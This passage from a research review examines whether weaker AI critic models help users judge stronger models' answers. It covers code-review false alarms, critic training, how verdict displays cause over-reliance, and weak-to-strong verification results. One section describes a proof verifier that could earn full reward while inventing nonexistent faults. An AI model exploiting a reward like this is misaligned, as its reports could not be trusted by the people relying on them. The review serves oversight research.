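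The researchers read 470 of the discussions in which a developer had replied to an unresolved comment. In 67 of them, the developer rejected the comment as incorrect. One tool reported that a change had removed the Java setup steps and would break the build, but the developer pointed out that those steps had never existed. Another tool flagged the grammar of a message that was already correct.

In a larger group, 112 discussions, the developers had written the code that way on purpose. Often the tool had no access to the reason, such as a project-specific constraint. These comments were useless to the developer, but a better model with the same information might have made them too. In another 12 cases, the tool missed a fix already in the code. In 114 cases, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved, so many of the unresolved comments were correct.

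Incorrect suggestions thus make up 14% of the sampled discussions. This figure does not give the tools' precision or false alarm rate, because the sample leaves out comments that developers resolved or ignored without replying. A false alarm rate would also require counting the correct code changes that the tools did not comment on.

Resolution rates can also overstate how many faults were repaired. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. It mentions a deployment at the company Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, a figure that could include discussions closed just to clear the list. The rates also vary widely. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which about 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

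Some of the noise comes from how people set up the tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of review tools that run automatically on GitHub, found that most comment on every change, whether or not it needs a comment. The paper suggests that tools first decide whether a change needs review. OpenAI's reviewer is more selective and comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex.

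None of these studies tested a cheap critic on a stronger model's work, and the readers were developers who knew their own projects. The developer whose project had never had any Java setup steps could dismiss the warning at once. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject lacks that knowledge, so false flags would probably be a bigger problem for them.

### Price and guessing

A user might pay more for a critic in the hope of avoiding false alarms. A model's guessing rate on the factual test described earlier is a rough guide to its false confidence. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced that test because most benchmarks reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Judging critics only by their detection rate would similarly encourage developers to build critics that flag everything.

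The next table combines the GPT-6.2 results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Prices are standard rates in dollars per million tokens read and written.

| Model | Price | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 0.10 / 0.50 | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.50 | about 35% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 / 10 | 55% |
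| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 / 20 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 / 20 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | 59% |

The most expensive model guesses most often, and the two cheapest guess less often than either GPT-6.2 model. Guessing rates can differ by a factor of two or more between models at the same price. These figures are for answering questions rather than criticising answers, but they give no reason to expect a more expensive critic to be more cautious.

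A model with a low guessing rate can still be unreliable when it does answer. Muse Ember declines to answer 64% of the questions. It gets about 21 in 100 right and, based on its guessing rate, about 14 wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets about 35 right and 23 wrong, so roughly 40% of the answers each model gives are wrong. Because Muse Ember declines more often, it gives 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Haiku 5.5, but also 14 fewer right ones. A critic that became quieter in this way would raise fewer false flags, but users would have no more reason to believe any particular flag.

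The same figures suggest that not all strong models leave few errors to find. By the same calculation, about 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers on this test are wrong, and about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's, so a critic of either would face an error rate close to the 5% in the invented example. GPT-6.2 Astra knows more of the facts than Gemini 4 Carbon but guesses at most of those it doesn't know. Even if it knew 70% of the facts, about one in five of its answers would be wrong. A very strong model can still make enough errors on hard factual questions to keep a critic's precision up.

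### Training a second checker

Some false alarms come from how developers train critics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it according to

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is an expert's. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because step 7 leaves something out. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but complains about a gap in step 2 that does not exist, earns the full reward. The training itself thus left room for invented faults like CriticGPT's.

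To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that an invented gap could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and the verifier had trained on its judgements, so some of the rise may come from errors the meta-verifier misses.

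*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar check both to score verifiers and to train them. A model checks each error the verifier claims to have found against an expert's notes, without grading the proof from scratch, and records any false alarms.

A second checker can also work as a filter after training. In *CAPE* (2025), a meta-verifier rates each issue that a verifier raises, and the system discards those with low ratings. The verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without this step and 4% of the time with it. If the hypothetical critic's false flags fell in the same proportion, they would drop from 95 to 20. Its precision would rise from 17% to 50%, provided the filter kept all 20 true flags. A real filter will probably discard some true flags.

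### The cost of a quieter critic

Defenders of cheap critics can reply that developers can make them report fewer problems, as OpenAI did with its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy safeguard, so they accepted "modestly reduced recall" (a somewhat lower detection rate) in return for fewer false alarms. They could adjust this trade-off through instructions alone, from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

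When GPT-5 reviewed code with a default prompt and saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved the results further. Over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, although people who ignore a comment may not react.

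Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how many errors a critic misses when it is adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. They used fairly weak models to imitate a critic facing problems it could not reliably solve. A simple way to adjust such a critic is voting, in which the model judges the same solution many times and rejects it only if enough verdicts are negative. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. Additional votes help only up to a point, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Using different models may not help much either. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

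Nie and colleagues' alternative splits the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists every possible error. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator's narrower question is easier than judging a whole solution. When the open model gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, it rated a wrong solution as more suspect than a right one 68% of the time. When it judged specific proposed errors, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

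The table gives the detection rates for gpt-oss-120b on these problems when the researchers capped the false alarm rate at different levels.

| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Voting | Proposer and validator | The same, with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |

Halving the permitted false alarms loses about a quarter of the errors caught with voting, but almost none with the trained validator. The results with zero false alarms are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result. A user would have to set the threshold in advance, perhaps from a small sample, and some false alarms would get through. The two-part method also takes many more model calls than a single critique, which reduces the saving from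 using a cheap model.

How often the critic should raise an alarm depends on who reads its critiques. The next table applies the net-gain condition to the measured detection rates, using the same invented values as before: 50 errors in 1,000 answers, *u* at 0.3, *c* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.1. It assumes the critic raises as many false alarms as the cap allows. Each entry is the number of mistakes avoided per 1,000 answers, minus the number of correct answers the user abandons.

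| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Voting, *w* = 5% | Voting, *w* = 10% | Trained validator, *w* = 5% | Trained validator, *w* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

With voting, the loosest setting is best for a user who abandons a correct answer after one in every 20 false flags. A user who does so after one in every 10 gains almost nothing from that setting and does best with the strictest. With the trained validator, the strictest setting is best for both users.

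## The case that presentation decides: users defer to verdicts and check evidence

The net-gain condition treats users' reactions to a flag as fixed, but they may depend on whether the critic shows a verdict, its reasons, a confidence score, or only the passages it found. On the third view, the same critic can help or harm users depending on which of these it shows.

In the Suez Canal example, the critic wrongly objects to the statement that the canal has no locks. A user who sees the verdict of "inaccurate" and the argument about sea levels may well delete a true sentence, but one who sees only the results of the critic's web search, without its opinion, will probably find a passage mentioning the lack of locks and keep the sentence.

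### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by changing the display while keeping the critic the same. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

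The critic was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts with a search engine. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict.

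The critic was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while unassisted people recruited online averaged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the critic's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the unassisted people.

Ten separate groups of about 72 people then judged the uncertain sentences. One group worked without help, eight saw different selections from the critic's output, and the last saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups on the 280 sentences.

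| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasons and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3%, but the statistical results and the breakdown in the table both fit 67.3%.

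Over the 280 sentences, raters who saw reasons and verdicts made about 25 more correct judgements than unassisted raters when the critic was right and 18 fewer when it was wrong. The net gain of 7 could easily be due to chance. Raters who saw only search results and quotations benefited less when the critic was right but lost nothing when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 17.

The paper's sample report, on a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C, shows what these raters had to do for themselves. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. Someone who sees only the quotations has to compare the two numbers and decide what they imply, while a reader of the full report can skip to the verdict, "Accurate".

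The harm from wrong verdicts with reasons is the most certain of these results, and the advantage of evidence is less so. Evidence was the only display that clearly beat working alone, but with nine displays compared, one could do so by chance. Overall accuracy with evidence was also not significantly higher than with the reasons and verdicts.

A bare verdict also helped when it was right, and when it was wrong, the harm was too small to be sure of. Adding a confidence score made the harm clear, even though every score on these sentences was between 50% and 62%, low enough that it might have made people cautious.

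Two displays made no clear difference compared with working alone. Raters scored 68.7% when they saw search results without the selected quotations and 64.9% when they saw two opposing reports. They may have ignored the opposing reports, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

People over-relied on the critic despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong, and a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem. The researchers offered new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were right. Unassisted raters then scored 67.1% instead of 61.4% on the sentences that the critic got wrong, so they were presumably trying harder. But raters who saw reasons and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters who worked alone. Evidence also takes time to read.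 Every display slowed raters down, and search results and quotations were among the slowest.

Compared with evidence alone, reasons and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the critic was right and lowered it by about 19 when the critic was wrong. If raters reacted the same way to a better critic, the two displays would do equally well when it was right about 74% of the time, so adding reasons and verdicts would help only above roughly that level. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the critic was more confident.

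A critic can pass that mark overall even if most of the errors it reports aren't real. The hypothetical critic was right about 875 of the strong model's 1,000 answers, but only 17% of its flags pointed to real errors. Users would act on those flags, so it would be safer to show the evidence for them without a verdict.

### How close this comes to a weak critic

On these 280 sentences, the critic was less accurate than its readers and not much better than chance, but its search results still helped them. The sentences came from real chatbot answers and the readers were not professional fact-checkers, so this part of the experiment closely resembles the situation of an ordinary user with a weak critic.

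The main difference is that the critic was probably at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers, not a cheaper, weaker one. It also had special training and a search engine. It did badly on these sentences because they were hard. A cheap critic will also make mistakes on easy sentences, where readers might catch them more often.

The researchers also chose sentences on which the critic's confidence was low. A cheap critic may also be wrong with high confidence, and a score of 95% next to a wrong verdict could do more damage than one of 60%.

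A weak critic might also find worse evidence. Jain and colleagues counted the critic as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it found were good. The experiment therefore does not show how people react to irrelevant or misleading quotations.

### Practised readers

The critic helped less as the raters gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly without help, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full report, with reasons, verdicts and a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Perhaps experienced raters could find the evidence themselves, so the critic added little beyond its verdicts and the reasons for them.

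Practice may also have affected the study's main practical result. Jain and colleagues proposed accepting the critic's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asking people about the other sentences. With a majority vote of unassisted people, this method was right on 89.3% of all sentences. With people who saw search results and quotations, it was right on 91.3%. But the second group was open to people who had taken part before. In the later round, the method scored 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with assisted people, so practice may account for much of the earlier gain.

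A user who asks once about an unfamiliar subject is more like the raters in the earlier rounds, while someone who checks the same kind of answer every day is more like the raters in the last round and may be better off without the critic's verdicts.

### Two suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions covered factual knowledge, long documents, advanced science and detecting deception. On average, the model scored about 19 points higher than people.

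The researchers gave people help on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, people were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% of the time after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question, so the suggestions raised people's accuracy to about the model's level but not meaningfully above it.

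The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Unlike the raters who saw wrong verdicts with reasons, people did no worse on average when the model was wrong. This may be because they already got so few of these hard questions right that their accuracy had little room to fall.

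Participants who saw two answers tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, such as by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people mainly about the parts where the model's confidence was low. This did not produce the same imbalance between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by about 42 points on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam. There were few questions of either kind. Accuracy did not change on deception, where the model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered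 whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

In these experiments the model gave its own answers rather than critiquing another model's. Those answers most resemble critiques that propose a correction, which a user may accept without checking whether the original answer was wrong.

### Explanations and sources

Evidence and argument also have different effects when a model defends its own answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The questions were hard and had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three real sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people then gave the right answer.

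| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone improved their accuracy in both cases. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that improvement.

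If people reacted the same way to a more accurate assistant, an explanation with sources would work better than sources alone once the assistant was right about 57% of the time. The corresponding figure from the fact-checking experiment was 74%, so how accurate an assistant must be before its explanations are worth showing probably varies a lot between tasks.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who talked through their reasoning as they worked clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment, so users probably check less when nobody is watching.

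The sources were real and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that having sources at all made an answer more credible, so users could trust a critic more even if the links it attached were irrelevant.

Contradictions also seemed to alert people to errors. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7% after a consistent one. A critic could therefore help by pointing out contradictions, which users can confirm without knowing the subject. But the effect comes from three questions, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*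 (2025) describes another experiment with an assistant called Theta, in which inconsistent answers made people less confident but no more accurate.

Users may also miss the point of a critique that leaves out its verdict. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most types of pushback did not reliably make people realise that a statement was inaccurate, and the structure of the responses may have hidden the correction. A critic that finds a source dating the nationalisation of the Suez Canal to 1956 should at least quote it next to the sentence in the answer that gives 1952.

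### People who check and still get it wrong

Some people check carefully and become more confident in a wrong answer. For *Confirmation Bias*, a study led by Modulo Research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

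Half of the participants also received six guidelines from GPT-4 on what to look up to test its answer. The guidelines did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people's confidence in its answer rose after they saw it and again after they did their own research. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant used all the guidelines on a medical question, found nothing that specifically disputed the answer, and concluded that it must be right.

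Poor guidelines were part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the guidelines for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The share rose to only 55% among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. GPT-4 was in effect critiquing its own answers, and a different model might have produced better guidelines. But a weaker critic could easily lead users to check the wrong things too.

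In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 before they answered. Those given no other help were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% the model scored alone. People who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, not clearly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. People who sent none did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. That can raise accuracy without anyone finding an error in the chatbot's reasoning.

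Users also don't always act on their doubts. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. The researchers had ordinary citations in one task and the PaperTrail interface in the other. The interface split the model's answers into claims, matched them with evidence from the papers, marked unsupported claims, and showed points in the papers that the answers had left out.

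The researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest this was because editing was demanding, time was short and the extra information cluttered the screen. They measured reliance by the number of characters people changed, so the study could have missed important corrections that change only a few characters, such as fixing a wrong date. Still, survey results showing that users are more sceptical after reading critiques would be weak evidence that they catch more errors.

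### What the critique makes people look at

Even without a verdict, a critique influences which parts of an answer the user thinks about. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) hints at a similar effect in scientific peer review.

The trial used one paper that a conference had rejected. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new reviewers read a critique by ChatGPT that listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two chose to consult the paper itself.

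The shared list of points may have pulled everyone towards the borderline. The narrower range could also be a coincidence, since there was only one paper and each group had different people. If the effect is real, removing the verdict does not solve the problem, because this critique had none. A user might judge every listed objection sensibly and still miss a serious error that the critic left out.

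The opposite problem is a critique full of trivial points. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a large randomised study in which AI feedback led conference reviewers to revise their reports, so people do act on it. It also cites a study of papers from *Nature*-family journals, in which AI reviewers found issues that people had missed but were too critical of minor points.

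### Getting users to think before they defer

Some designs make users do part of the reasoning before they can accept the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. One group first answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

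The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds of question brought no clear benefit over asking about assumptions alone. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a developer who chose by asking users would have picked the less effective design. A critic could also ask what an answer takes for granted, though a method that works for writing plans may not work for factual answers.

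Another approach is to make users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Users often dislike such measures, and Ghosh and colleagues note that in one earlier study the most effective ones were also the most frustrating. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a trial in which 50 students would first complete their own review of a piece of research. Some would then receive AI feedback while the others continued alone for the same length of time. This would separate the effect of the feedback from that of spending longer on the work.

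Expertise protects users only slightly from wrong verdicts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions also got these questions wrong, but significantly less often. When people saw only the AI's reasoning, the tutors had no clear advantage.

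### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed ordinary users a weaker model's critique of a stronger model's answer, and a search of research papers found no experiment that did. The search also found none that varied the critic's strength, or that told some users the critic was a cheap model and others that it was a leading one. The search was limited, so such experiments may exist.

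The closest match is *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), in which people decided whether a machine translation was good enough to share, saw feedback on its quality, and decided again. Some saw a language model's explanation or highlighted errors, which are much like a critique. Others saw questions and answers or a back-translation into the original language, and had to work out for themselves whether something was wrong. In the table, over-reliance means switching to a wrong decision after the feedback, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong one.

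| Feedback | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlighted errors | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Table of questions and answers | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 7.2% | 21.1% |

The explanation misled people most often, as the fact-checking experiment would suggest. The table of questions and answers did better on both measures, so a design can reduce over-reliance without making people ignore good feedback. With every kind of feedback, people kept a wrong decision more often than they switched from a correct decision to a wrong one, perhaps because they had to decide before they saw the feedback.

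It is also unclear whether users would be more careful if they knew the critic was a cheaper model. They might discount its good objections along with its bad ones, or they might ignore the label. The raters at Google DeepMind saw confidence scores barely above 50% and still followed wrong verdicts, so a "cheaper model" label may not stop over-reliance.

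## Whether a weaker model can find a stronger model's errors

Even a well-presented critique can help only if the critic has found an error. A weaker model has less knowledge than the stronger model it checks, and the errors a strong model still makes tend to be the hardest to spot. There was a hint of this in the 2022 summary experiment, where larger models' answers were harder to criticise. Later experiments paired many models with one another and measured how much the difference in strength matters.

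### Early signs that it can

Evidence from 2024 tentatively suggested that weaker models can find a stronger model's errors. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models whether each of about 3,800 answers was correct. The answers came from eight models, ranging from small versions of Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4, and covered mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, programming and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Models that were better at answering were generally better critics, but some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers accurately, sometimes more accurately than the stronger model judged its own.

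Training helped small critics. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques, had an F1 score of 65, while GPT-3.5 scored between 51 and 70 depending on the prompt. F1 combines precision and the detection rate. Because about 52% of the answers were wrong, a critic that flagged every answer would have scored 68. Only GPT-4 and, with one prompt, GPT-3.5 scored higher, so these scores are a poor guide to whether a weak critic would have been useful. The weaker critics were also inconsistent across prompts. Vicuna-13b flagged 22% of the answers with one prompt and less than 5% with another that asked it to reason first.

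### Fifteen models checking one another

A more systematic experiment had less hopeful results. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used each of 15 models as both the answering model and the critic. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems requiring logical or scientific reasoning in ordinary language.

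Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers picked eight of these attempts for the critics to judge, four right and four wrong where possible. Each critic received the problem and the model's answer but no answer key, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict.

The critics caught a smaller share of errors when the answering model was stronger. On mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. If a strong model made 50 errors in 1,000 answers, as in the earlier example, a critic that caught 17% of them would find eight or nine.

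Those two figures may exaggerate the effect of model strength, because Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the critic, and models often rate answers like their own too favorably. But detection rates fell in all three subjects and for nearly all the critics, so this similarity can't fully explain the drop.

#### Why strong models' errors are harder to see

Weak models often make obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models are more likely to miss something early and then reason consistently from the mistake. For example, a weak model solving *x*² = 3*x* might write that 3² is 6. A stronger one might divide both sides by *x*, conclude that *x* = 3, and confirm this by substitution, missing the other solution, *x* = 0. A critic that reads line by line will easily find the first error but may well approve the second answer.

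Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in individual cases, then had another model label surface errors in many answers. These errors became less common as the answering models got stronger. The labelling model will have made some mistakes, but the trend was clear.

#### Silence on most questions, false alarms on hard ones

Most of the critics approved more than 70% of correct answers in nearly every pairing, and almost all correct answers when the answering model was strong. A user checking a strong model's answers would therefore seldom see a groundless objection. The critics' usual mistake with these answers was approving wrong ones, which a user would encounter often.

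Gupta and Joshi report that critics rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Critics tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the answer they are judging, so a critic that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In the same experiment, 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems came with a mistake in the critic's own solution. If a critic offers a different final answer without pointing to a fault in the original working, the user has reason to suspect that the critic is wrong.

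#### Whether to pay for a better critic

On average across all the problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at checking answers. This was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the critics' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard language problems, a critic's solving ability made almost no difference, and the critics did worse than guessing.

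Zhou and colleagues also used critics as filters. The answering model wrote 64 answers to a problem, the critic discarded those it considered wrong, and the researchers measured the share of remaining answers that were correct. They compared two critics, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When the answering model was strong, the critics were about equally useful only because neither helped much, with filtering raising the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. So a user with a strong answering model would lose little by choosing the cheaper critic, and might lose little by using none.

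The reverse arrangement, with a stronger model checking a weaker model's answers, worked better. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore do better with a cheaper answering model and a stronger critic, though filtering requires many answers to each question.

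### Newer critics

Most of those models are now old, and today's cheap models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4o was. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 critics on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time. All the errors in the solutions were the models' own. The problems came from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and most had no short final answer to check. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct and properly justified.

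The table gives results for some of the critics. Each score is the average of the critic's accuracy on correct solutions and on flawed ones, so a critic that approved everything would score 50%.

| Critic | Whether the solution is correct | Where the first error is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 81.9% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% |
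| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Two of the cheaper critics did well at judging whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues' published averages imply that GPT-5-Mini caught about 82% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged about 18% of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B caught about 16% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct ones. The weak critics here approved nearly everything, like the critics in the 15-model experiment. Size didn't predict performance well, since gpt-oss-20B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than three times as large. The critics' ranking roughly followed how well they could solve such problems themselves.

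These averages somewhat overstate how well the critics check stronger models, because 72 of the 200 solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors were the easiest to catch. Only 4 of those 72 solutions were entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find errors in the two stronger models' solutions.

#### Knowing where the error is

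A user needs to know where the error is, and gpt-oss-20B was much worse at locating errors than at judging the whole solution. Asking it to mark every step as right or wrong raised its score for locating the first error from 46.1% to 66.4%. The same change made some other critics worse at catching errors, so it's worth trying both prompts.

The gap between noticing an error and locating it also appears outside competition mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled answers on medicine, science, programming, law and other subjects in which experts had identified the errors. GPT-4o distinguished correct from flawed answers to PhD-level science questions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at naming the error. A cheap critic that works well in one subject may also work badly in another. The small reasoning model o3-mini did well at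 naming errors in science and very badly in law, although there were few legal questions.

The hardest test used arguments with the right verdict on a piece of code but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and human programmers did so 26% of the time. The programmers often disagreed with one another, so some of these errors may have been matters of opinion. Users face the same difficulty when a strong model's conclusion is right but its explanation is wrong.

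#### A cheap critic of a 2026 model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests an arrangement closer to what a user would have today. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Several models reviewed the pieces, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from an earlier generation.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
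|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 29% |

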